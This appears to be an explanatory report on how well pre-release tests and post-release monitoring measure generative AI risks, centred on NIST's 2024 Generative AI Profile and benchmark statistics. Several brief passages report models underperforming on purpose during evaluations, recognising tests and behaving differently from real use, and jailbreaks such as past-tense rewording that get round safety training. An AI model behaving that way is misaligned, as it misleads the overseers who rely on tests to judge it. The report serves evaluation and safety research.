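# Testing generative AI before release: how well risks can be measured, and what monitoring and incident reports add

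## What tests before release and monitoring afterwards are meant to show

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or computer code on request, using patterns that a neural network has learned from very large collections of examples. Pre-deployment testing is the usual name for the tests that developers, and some outside researchers and government bodies, run on these systems before release. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how a system behaves and how it affects people once it is in at least partial real use.

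Companies and governments base release decisions partly on tests, so it matters how well the results predict what happens after release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, concluded that pre-deployment evaluations "often fail to predict real-world behaviour". The US standards agency had already called the measurement of generative AI risks immature in 2024. The difficulty comes partly from the systems and partly from the tests.

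### Risk, and why a test score does not supply it

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, whereas a capability score is the share of a set of tasks that a model gets right under test conditions.

In a hypothetical example, patients send a hospital's chatbot 100,000 questions a month, and 2% of the questions describe symptoms that need urgent care. The chatbot misses the urgency in 5% of those, and one in ten of the patients affected stays at home as a result. The expected number of patients who wrongly stay at home is then 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10, or ten a month. An exam-style test can help estimate only the 5%, and only if its questions resemble the ones patients send. The calculation does not cover severity, which is how those ten patients fare. A more accurate chatbot can even do more harm. If it misses only 3% of urgent cases but patients follow its advice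 twice as often, the expected number rises from ten to twelve a month.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that capability tests measure what a model can do and do not measure risk on their own. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tried to include the severity of harm in the test. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, asked specialists to rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and scored AI recommendations against the ratings. Leading models had by then come close to full marks on traditional tests of medical knowledge, yet their advice carried the potential for severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing at all carried that potential in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the models' severe errors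 were omissions, where the model left out something the patient needed. These results are a much closer measure of risk than an exam score, but they still show only potential harm, because they assume that a doctor carries out the advice as written.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network. A system, or application, adds instructions, data, tools, filters and an interface to it. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

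An assistant at Vanderbilt Health, a hospital group in Tennessee, shows how much the second layer can contain. The assistant, which the hospital has added to its patient portal, asks follow-up questions and then drafts the patient's message to the care team. The model comes from OpenAI. The hospital supplies a rule against offering medical advice, along with its own triage protocols and national nursing guidelines, which the software looks up and attaches to each question (a technique called retrieval-augmented generation). OpenAI could not have tested this combination before releasing the model, because the combination did not yet exist.

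The layer added on top of a model can change results a good deal. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots that ran on the same model. One had an elaborate design for preparing patients for an appointment, and the other had only minimal instructions. Across 866 conversations, patients and clinicians both rated the designed version significantly higher, and the clinicians did not know which chatbot they were rating. The two groups' ratings did not significantly correlate, so a hospital that collected only one kind would have learned little about the other.

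Wu and colleagues similarly found that clinical products that look up medical sources made fewer severe errors than general models. A prompt asking for complete recommendations raised the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical products. Products did worse when testers typed cases in by hand than in automated tests through the programming interface, although the two rounds took place at different times.

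### Why generative systems are harder to test than ordinary software

A hospital's appointment-booking program accepts a date and returns a free slot. A tester can list the kinds of input, write down the correct output for each, and rerun these tests whenever the code changes.

Nearly every part of that procedure fails for generative systems. The first difficulty Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) raise in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* is that the systems are open-ended. Their makers deliberately leave the range of uses undefined, which makes it hard to say what a test should measure. Patients can type anything, in any language and any order, and small changes of wording matter. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training. The output also varies from run to run because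 the software picks its words partly at random, so one good answer does not guarantee that the next will be good.

People may also use a system in ways that nobody planned for. They may talk to a chatbot for months and come to depend on it, a risk that no single exchange will show. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists the ways a system changes after release: the supplier brings out a new model version, the organisation using it adjusts the instructions, and the documents it draws on change. Each of these can alter the answers, and a test result strictly applies only to the version tested.

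### The kinds of evidence, in the order they usually arrive

Benchmarks tend to come first because they are quick to run. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for instance several hundred questions from medical licensing exams. Such a test lets a hospital compare candidate models on equal terms, but it doesn't show how any of them would handle a frightened patient who leaves out the important symptom. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, because most models eventually score too close to the top to be told apart, and test questions that end up in training data inflate the scores.

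Red teaming is a structured attempt to find a system's weaknesses by making it fail or cause harm. Unlike a fixed list of questions, it lets testers adapt to the system in front of them. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors examined how four chatbots, all since superseded, answered 222 questions from patients, and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. A red team that finds a failure proves that it exists, but finding none shows much less, because the result depends on who the testers are, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes another limit, which is that testers who play patients are not ill, so nothing the chatbot tells them can make them worse.

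Field testing has ordinary people use the system under realistic conditions. The hospital can learn what patients type, what they misread and whether they act on the answers. Such tests have been scarce. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system. Field tests are also too small to detect rare harms. If 300 patients use a chatbot and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in a hundred, at the usual 95% confidence level.

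A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Researchers use these studies for both helpful tasks and dangerous ones, such as work with pathogens. Wu and colleagues ran one with 101 American generalist doctors, each of whom handled some cases with conventional resources and others with AI available. AI assistance improved the doctors' performance, but they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions the AI had made. The model's score alone could not have shown this. Random assignment lets researchers conclude that access to AI caused a difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that random assignment alone does not show that the result applies to other people, other tasks or a later version of the system.

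Staged release gives the system to a few users before the rest. Vanderbilt Health began with a single primary-care clinic and planned to add others over the following months. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut started its chatbot as a trial version for a limited number of adult patients, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT*. A more cautious variant is shadow mode, in which the system processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. Staging limits how many people an early fault can hurt, particularly if the organisation has decided in advance what would make it stop the release. It catches common faults that appear quickly but will miss rare or slow ones. Patients at the first clinic may also differ from those at clinics added later.

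Monitoring supplies the large numbers that the earlier stages lack. Ziosi and colleagues sort the data into three groups: where models are used, how people interact with the applications, and what harms or wider effects follow. Harm is the hardest of these to observe. Vanderbilt Health says it tracks how patients use the assistant and whether they get an answer sooner, neither of which counts harms.

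Records of real use can reveal risks that a test made of single, self-contained questions cannot detect. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and picked out 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated roughly one in five as high-risk. When the judge scored the same answers again with a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, it rated about one in four of the conversations that had looked safe as unsafe for that particular user. Advice on fasting, for example, does most adults no harm but can be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. The proportions are rough, since the volunteers were paid members of a crowdsourcing site and the ratings came from a language model rather than clinicians. The ratings also measure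 only risk, and what happened to the users is unknown.

Incident reports come last, after an AI system has contributed to harm. Weidinger and colleagues give an example from medicine, where reports to the US vaccine database helped to uncover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Reports can reveal a harm that no tester had thought of, but they can't be used on their own to work out how often it occurs. People report voluntarily, so the databases lean towards events that attracted public attention. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how much people use the system, and usually only the companies have that figure.

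### Validity and reliability

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes, is meant to detect bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A hospital that chose a model for its high BBQ score, to protect patients from prejudiced advice, may simply have chosen one that is good at reasoning. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that developers report with a commercial release.

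External validity concerns whether a result from test conditions holds in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained models to sound warm and empathetic, as a hospital might request. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Testers can also understate what a model can do if they allow it less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance to avoid this.

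Reliability means that repeating a measurement gives the same result. Suppose that a chatbot, asked twenty times about the same chest pain, recommends emergency care seventeen times. A test that asks only once will record a pass or a fail by chance. Results also vary with the wording of a question. When Wu and colleagues changed details of their cases that made no difference to the right treatment, every model performed worse. The choice of questions also affects the score. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, so it cannot show that the model is better than one that scores 87%. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

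Here, a field's measurement counts as mature when its tests are valid, repeatable and comparable with one another, and when someone has shown that they predict real outcomes. The last condition is the hardest to meet because it requires data from after release.

### Who does the testing

Developers are the first to test a model and know the most about it. They usually publish their results in a system card, a report released with the model. But they have a product to sell, and they cannot foresee every system that customers will build on the model.

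The organisations that deploy a system know their own users. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) proposes that a hospital test candidate tools on its own cases, compare the output with that of its clinicians, and repeat the tests after any major change to the model, the instructions or how staff work. But few hospitals can look inside the model or find out what went into its training.

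Outside evaluators can check a developer's account, but their independence varies. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, defined its scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. Evaluators who see only a model's outputs may also miss risks that deeper access would expose. Testing can be expensive too. According to Weidinger and colleagues, a single run of one large academic benchmark suite on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

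Governments also test AI models, through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has built a software platform for running evaluations. They can fund work that no company has a reason to pay for, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models and on whoever runs the finished system for data about its use.

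## The US Generative AI Profile of 2024: an official finding that the tests fall short

In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, a guide to the risks of generative AI for organisations that build or use it. The guide, often called AI 600-1 or the Profile, frankly assesses the tests those organisations rely on.

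The Profile began with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed NIST to write a companion on generative AI to its existing AI Risk Management Framework. The framework divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A "profile" applies them to a particular technology or setting. NIST consulted a public working group through an online workspace and released a first draft in April 2024, three months before the final version.

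The working group limited itself to four concerns: governance, content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST suggests roughly 200 voluntary actions, most of which address one of these.

### Twelve risks, and how few of them a model's output can settle

| NIST's name for the risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
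| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Effects of the computing power that training and use require |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups, undesirably uniform output |
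| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, misplaced distrust, emotional entanglement |
| Information integrity | Cheaper misinformation and disinformation |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and new weaknesses for hackers to attack |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying, exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent |
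| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked |

NIST left out speculative risks from future systems and covered only those with some evidence behind them in 2024. Still, a tester cannot fully assess most of these risks by examining a model's output. Confabulation is the easiest to assess this way, since a tester can compare answers with known facts, but much of the danger comes from users believing false answers and acting on them. Emotional entanglement also depends on the user, and supplier risks depend on how the product was assembled.

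### Why NIST found the tests inadequate

NIST gave several reasons why these risks are hard to estimate, including the wide range of uses, the secrecy about what models were trained on, and the "generally immature state" of the science of measuring AI and its safety. In an appendix, it expanded on the last reason, writing that current tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or mismatched to the setting where people will use the system.

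One of the profile's examples is the use of exams designed for humans. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. NIST said that such results do not guarantee validity or reliability in the field the exam covers. It did not explain why, but the reasoning is familiar from educational testing. A medical licensing exam samples a small part of what a doctor must be able to do. This works tolerably well for people because a candidate who can name the right drug for a heart attack has usually also spent years on hospital wards and can see when a patient is struggling to breathe. A model that can answer the exam questions may have none of those other abilities.

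NIST made a similar point about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Suppose ten testers spend a day on a hospital's chatbot and find 30 prompts that make it recommend a dangerous dose. The hospital knows of 30 faults to fix, but it can't tell whether patients will meet such a fault once in a hundred conversations or once in a million, because the testers chose prompts to make the chatbot fail. To measure reliability, the testers would need to run a sample of ordinary prompts several times each.

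The appendix's broadest criticism is that most testing took place in laboratory conditions, using benchmark datasets and computer simulations. NIST warned that the results may not carry over to real use, and it expected the gap to be wider for generative AI because the technology is sensitive to wording and has many different uses. Effects that build up slowly or spread across a whole economy are even harder to estimate in advance.

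NIST based the appendix on its working group's discussions, not on experiments. It hedged the central sentences with "may" and gave no figure for how often tests had predicted wrongly. The finding matters mainly because it came from a national measurement agency, which concluded that developers were releasing products without adequate ways to measure their risks. NIST also treated existing practice as a stopgap until someone develops rigorous methods of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that work early in a system's life.

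### The remedies

NIST's main remedy is to involve more people from outside the development team, through what it calls structured public feedback. Participatory methods, such as focus groups, small user studies and surveys, suit the early stages of design. NIST says that field tests with enough participants can estimate how likely a harm is in real interactions, but it does not say this about participatory methods or red teaming.

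The appendix describes four kinds of red team. Members of the general public bring their own experience and tend to be more effective in large groups. Experts in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity can look for faults that others would not recognise. Teams that combine the two help where specialists are scarce, since a few experts can check or improve the prompts that lay members write. In the fourth kind, people work alongside a generative AI system, which can cost less than using people alone and may turn up different harms. NIST adds that red-teaming results need further analysis before anyone bases a decision on them.

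Each suggested action has a code. MS-2.5-001, the first action under item 2.5 of the "measure" function, is to avoid extrapolating a system's performance from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments. MS-4.2-002 is to evaluate the system in real-world scenarios to reveal problems that controlled tests might hide.

MS-2.13-001 is more demanding. It asks organisations to build a measurement error model for each metric they use before release, as a way to demonstrate construct validity. Such a model describes statistically how far a score departs from the thing it stands for. Suppose that a hospital uses software to flag unsafe answers from its chatbot, and that doctors' checks show the software catches 80% of unsafe answers but also flags 5% of safe ones. If it flags 8% of all answers, the true share of unsafe answers, *p*, satisfies

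0.80 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*) = 0.08,

which gives *p* = 0.04. The raw score was twice the true rate, and more than half of the flags were false alarms. The correction still rests on the doctors' idea of "unsafe", and whether that is the right idea is a further question about validity.

The Profile leaves each organisation to set its own minimum thresholds for approving a release, according to its tolerance for risk (action GV-1.3-002). Two hospitals could therefore follow every suggestion, get identical results for the same chatbot and reach opposite decisions about releasing it.

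### The missing record of incidents

NIST also found a gap in measurement after release. "Formal channels do not currently exist to report and document AI incidents," it wrote in 2024. Several public databases existed, but their operators decided case by case what to include, and some went by the amount of media coverage. Some industries already had reporting rules that could apply to AI, such as those for breaches of health data and crashes of autonomous vehicles (action MG-4.3-003). No equivalent rule covered a chatbot that gave someone dangerous advice. Several jurisdictions have since introduced reporting duties.

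Because there is no systematic record of harm, nobody can check whether systems that did well in tests went on to cause less harm. NIST suggested that organisations at least keep their own records of errors, near misses and negative impacts (MG-4.3-002). These records would help the organisation but would not let outsiders compare products.

### What a mature field looks like

NIST called the science of evaluation immature but did not describe what a mature one would need. Weidinger and colleagues say it would need theories that produce testable hypotheses, instruments whose results are consistent and generalise, and steady refinement of both. They contrast this with benchmarks, which researchers usually build quickly and expect to be much less useful within months.

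Their requirements help specify the conditions for measurement maturity. A claim that a test is valid needs a theory of what the test measures, stated clearly enough that evidence could contradict it. For results to be comparable, different laboratories must follow the same procedure, and an institution usually has to choose it. To show that a test predicts real outcomes, somebody has to record what happened to users and compare it with the test results.

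Drug safety comes closest to a model for that last condition. Developers test a drug in stages so that few people are exposed to it early on, and manufacturers keep reporting adverse events after approval because some side effects appear only in wide use. Testing can then be changed in response to the reports. Weidinger and colleagues describe how a US database of medical device incidents revealed failures linked to patients' race, which informed new guidelines on whom trials should include.

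Car safety shows how long it can take to work out what to measure. Early efforts focused on drivers, through licences, lessons and laws against drink-driving. As deaths kept rising, attention moved to how well the car protected its occupants in a crash and later, in Europe, the pedestrians and cyclists it might hit. A US law of 1966 created an agency with the power to enforce standards, and by the early 1980s its monitoring had led to recalls of millions of vehicles and tyres. Weidinger and colleagues cite a government estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. That figure reflects both safety technology, such as seat belts, and the rules behind it, so it doesn't isolate what testing contributed.

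They mention aircraft only briefly, as machines that engineers simulate before anyone flies in them. Aviation also has a numerical safety target, which AI lacks. Certification rules require failures that would cause a crash to be extremely improbable, in practice about one in a billion per flight hour. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

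### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Staged exposure, compulsory reporting and the use of real outcomes to correct early tests can all be applied to AI without much difficulty. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of AI-written code that works but is often misunderstood by users. A benchmark that checks only whether code runs will miss this problem. Once monitoring reveals it, developers can add a test of how readable the code is.

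In some respects, AI should be easier to test than a drug. A laboratory can ask a model the same question ten thousand times at little cost and without hurting anyone. A company that runs a chatbot can also record every conversation, whereas a drug manufacturer rarely sees how patients take their pills.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a general-purpose chatbot has no stated use. A regulator approves a drug for a stated condition, so the people running the trial know which patients to recruit and what outcome to count. Doctors do prescribe drugs for other conditions, but the trial still tested a definite question. Weidinger and colleagues blame the open-endedness of chatbots for vague targets such as "general intelligence". They suggest starting with high-risk uses, such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable groups, and they acknowledge that choosing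 among these is a value judgement.

AI models also change quickly, whereas a drug sold today contains the same compound that was tested in its trial. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, so a developer may replace a model before a year-long trial of it ends. Findings can go out of date quickly too. In the Profile, published in July 2024, NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. During 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

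Aviation's methods are harder still to borrow. Proving a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by flying would take about three billion hours without a failure, by the same arithmetic that left a serious-harm rate of one in a hundred possible after 300 harmless cases. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of individual parts and the ways those failures can combine. A neural network has no such parts. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output.

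Models can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel vehicles to recognise the official emissions test and run more cleanly during it, which researchers uncovered by measuring exhaust on the road. Unlike those vehicles, a model can pick up the ability to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

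Most of these difficulties are less severe for a particular application than for a general model. A hospital can state what its chatbot is for, keep the version fixed, define an adverse event and count how many occur, much as it would in a drug trial. The developer of the underlying model can do little of this for all its customers. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy website, similarly recommends different tests for developers and for the companies that deploy their models. The comparison with drugs therefore supports demanding requirements for applications in risky settings but offers much less guidance on approving a general-purpose model.

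### The same finding in 2026

By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were calling this problem the "evaluation gap", the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in the real world. They attribute it to three weaknesses. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to, for example because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Good benchmark results do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and no set of tests can cover every way a system might fail.

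NIST had said much the same in 2024, but Bengio and colleagues had more evidence for their 2026 review. They write that tests "often" fall short, where NIST had written "may". They cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. They also raise problems that are absent from NIST's appendix. In experiments, models have underperformed when being evaluated, which is known as sandbagging, and some dangerous abilities are hard to test without asking a model to do something dangerous. Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable safety testing before release has become harder since the start of 2025.

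The agreement between the two documents is weaker support than it might seem, because both are expert syntheses and NIST took part of one grouping of its risks from an interim edition of the same international report. However, the report's 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which are all among NIST's twelve risks. So the criticism of testing does not seem to depend on which risks are considered.

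### The Profile's status in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the Profile. In mid-2026 the overview page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed it as a companion document, alongside a notice that the framework was under revision. The online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) cites one source of the changes, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction concerns the framework, but three of the Profile's twelve risks (information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias) cover closely related subjects, and removing them would not affect the Profile's criticism of testing.

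NIST has continued to work on measurement. Its ARIA pilot tested applications with people, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new service that grades models on data available nowhere else. On 9 December 2026, NIST opened comments on a draft that would replace the 2023 framework, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", a term NIST had also used in November when it announced a draft report on attacks against such systems (NIST, 2026). If NIST adopts version 2.0, the Profile will be a companion to a framework that NIST has replaced.

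## Benchmark scores: what a reanalysis of 22 models showed

In the Profile, NIST asked organisations to estimate how far each score departs from what it is meant to measure. In February 2026 it published a partial attempt to do this for ordinary benchmark results, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3). The report analysed the answers of 22 leading language models to three popular benchmarks and compared ways of calculating the margin of error.

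GPQA-Diamond, the smallest of the three, has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, according to *GPQA Diamond*, Liquid AI's description of how it runs the test. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite has exam-style questions in many languages.

### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like them

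A benchmark score is usually the share of questions a model gets right. Keller and colleagues point out that people use this number to measure two things. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind, including ones nobody has written yet. Readers normally want to know the generalized accuracy, since few people care whether a model can answer 198 particular science questions.

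The choice has little effect on the score but a large effect on its margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows why. If a test has *n* questions and the model answers each one *K* times, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) satisfies

SE² = (*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

*V* is how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question. *W* is the average variation between repeated answers to the same question. The error in benchmark accuracy depends only on *W*, because the questions are fixed, so enough repetition will shrink it to almost nothing. The error in generalized accuracy also depends on *V*, because another 198 questions might have been harder. In Miller's example, where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, asking every question twice cuts the variance of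 generalized accuracy by a third. Repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

Evaluators often calculate a single standard error from the spread of the question scores without saying which kind of accuracy they mean. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, says that this method gives valid margins for generalized accuracy but much too wide margins for benchmark accuracy. NIST also found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the fixed questions of GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. In such a case, the results show that one model did better on the test but don't establish that it is better at graduate science.

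### Comparing a score of 80% with one of 84%

Suppose a model gets 80% on GPQA-Diamond, answering each question once. The standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 198) = 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 86%. A rival scores 84%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. If all we have is the two scores, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.6²), or about 3.9 points. The rival's lead is therefore 4 points, give or take 7.6, and it could easily be nothing.

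A paired comparison makes better use of the same answers. Both models answered the same 198 questions, and only those that one got right and the other got wrong help determine which is better. A four-point lead is eight questions. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 59 questions, and a margin of eight among 59 could well be luck. But models tend to get the same questions wrong. If they disagree on only 12, and the rival gets ten of those right, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.7 points and the lead is statistically significant. If they disagree on 20 and the rival gets 14 right, the lead falls just short of significance. Readers can't tell from the headline scores which case applies, so Miller recommends publishing the paired difference with its own standard error.

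These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. A reading test may include a dozen questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may repeat one question in ten languages. When Miller accounted for these groups of related questions using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error roughly doubled on a multilingual mathematics test and tripled on a reading test called DROP. Developers who ignore the grouping will report standard errors that are far too small.

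Vals AI, a company that tests commercial models, has stopped running GPQA-Diamond on new releases because the scores have saturated. As of 1 September, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists the top model at 95.45% and the next at 95.20%. That gap equals half a question and is well below the test's standard error at this level, which is about 1.5 points.

### A statistical model of the questions

Keller and colleagues' main proposal is to use a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates how hard each question is along with how good each AI model is. Such models are common in other fields but rare among AI evaluators. In a simple version, the probability *p* that AI model *m* correctly answers question *i* satisfies

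ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*ₘ − *d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ ~ N(0, σ²).

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, known as the logit. It can be any number, while *p* stays between 0 and 1. The term *a*ₘ is the ability of the AI model. It is called a fixed effect because the evaluator wants to know the ability of these particular models. The term *d*ᵢ is the difficulty of the question. It is a random effect because the evaluator treats the questions as draws from a larger pool whose difficulties follow a bell curve with variance σ². Treating the questions this way lets the evaluator draw conclusions about questions outside the test. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes the same logit scale for ability and difficulty in item response theory, a closely related approach from educational testing.

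An AI model with an ability of 1.39 has odds of four to one, or an 80% chance, of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. On a harder question, with a difficulty of 1.39, ability and difficulty cancel and the chance is 50%. On an easier one, at −1.39, it is 94%. The model's expected score over these three questions is 75%, which is below 80% because the hard question lowers its chance by 30 points and the easy one raises it by only 14. An evaluator estimates generalized accuracy in the same way, by averaging *p* over the whole bell curve of question difficulties.

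On the real data, the GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the ordinary averages, but its confidence intervals were narrower. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, also reports stronger evidence from a GLMM. The evidence for one difference in factual correctness, between GPT-5.2 and the best-rated human reviewer, was borderline in an analysis of averages for each paper (p = 0.046) but very strong in a GLMM that used every review comment (p < 0.001).

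The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple statistical model above assumes that a hard question is harder for every AI model by the same amount. That would be wrong if one AI model were strong in chemistry and another in physics. Keller and colleagues say that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and that their results hold when the GLMM is well specified. A narrow interval from a badly specified GLMM would be misleading.

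The GLMM also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so "expert" questions were not reliably harder than "undergraduate" ones. This may be because people and models find different things difficult, or because the labels were never accurate.

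Tasks with similar average scores can differ in how consistently models answer the same question. A group of models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables of data and the other about judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, each model was fairly consistent when it met the same question again, and results varied mostly between questions. Answers to the same question varied more on the logic task. Someone using the models for table problems could try to find out which questions to avoid, but this would help less with the logic task.

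### No failures in 3,000 trials

For safety, the average score usually matters less than a rare and serious failure. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials of a chatbot and sees no harmful output. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.001, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If people use the chatbot 10 million times a day, that bound still allows up to 10,000 harmful outputs daily.

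The test doesn't rule out 10,000 failures, but the true number could be far lower, even zero. To rule out more than one failure a day at this volume, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

Even the 0.1% bound holds only if the trials resemble real use, with the same mix of requests, languages, settings and safeguards. If users raise dangerous subjects more often than the testers did, the bound no longer applies. The trials must also be independent. If the 3,000 trials were 100 prompts repeated 30 times each, and each prompt either always or never caused a failure, the repeats would add no information and the upper bound would be about 3%.

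In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful behaviour, instead of only recording whether a single answer was harmful. They call this likelihood the elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its words. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but it is much more worrying than one the model would never answer.

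These small probabilities add up. If 10,000 users each send a prompt with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though no single prompt would seem dangerous to a tester.

To forecast the worst prompts in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Let *S* be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other rare events, suggests that among the highest scores, ln *S* falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it, for instance to the score that only one prompt in 90,000 should exceed.

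The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer feel safe.

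A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an ordinary test with no failures gives no forecast at all. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model. Their simulated deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the test, far smaller than a popular chatbot's traffic. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, which would help more with ordinary users than with determined attackers.

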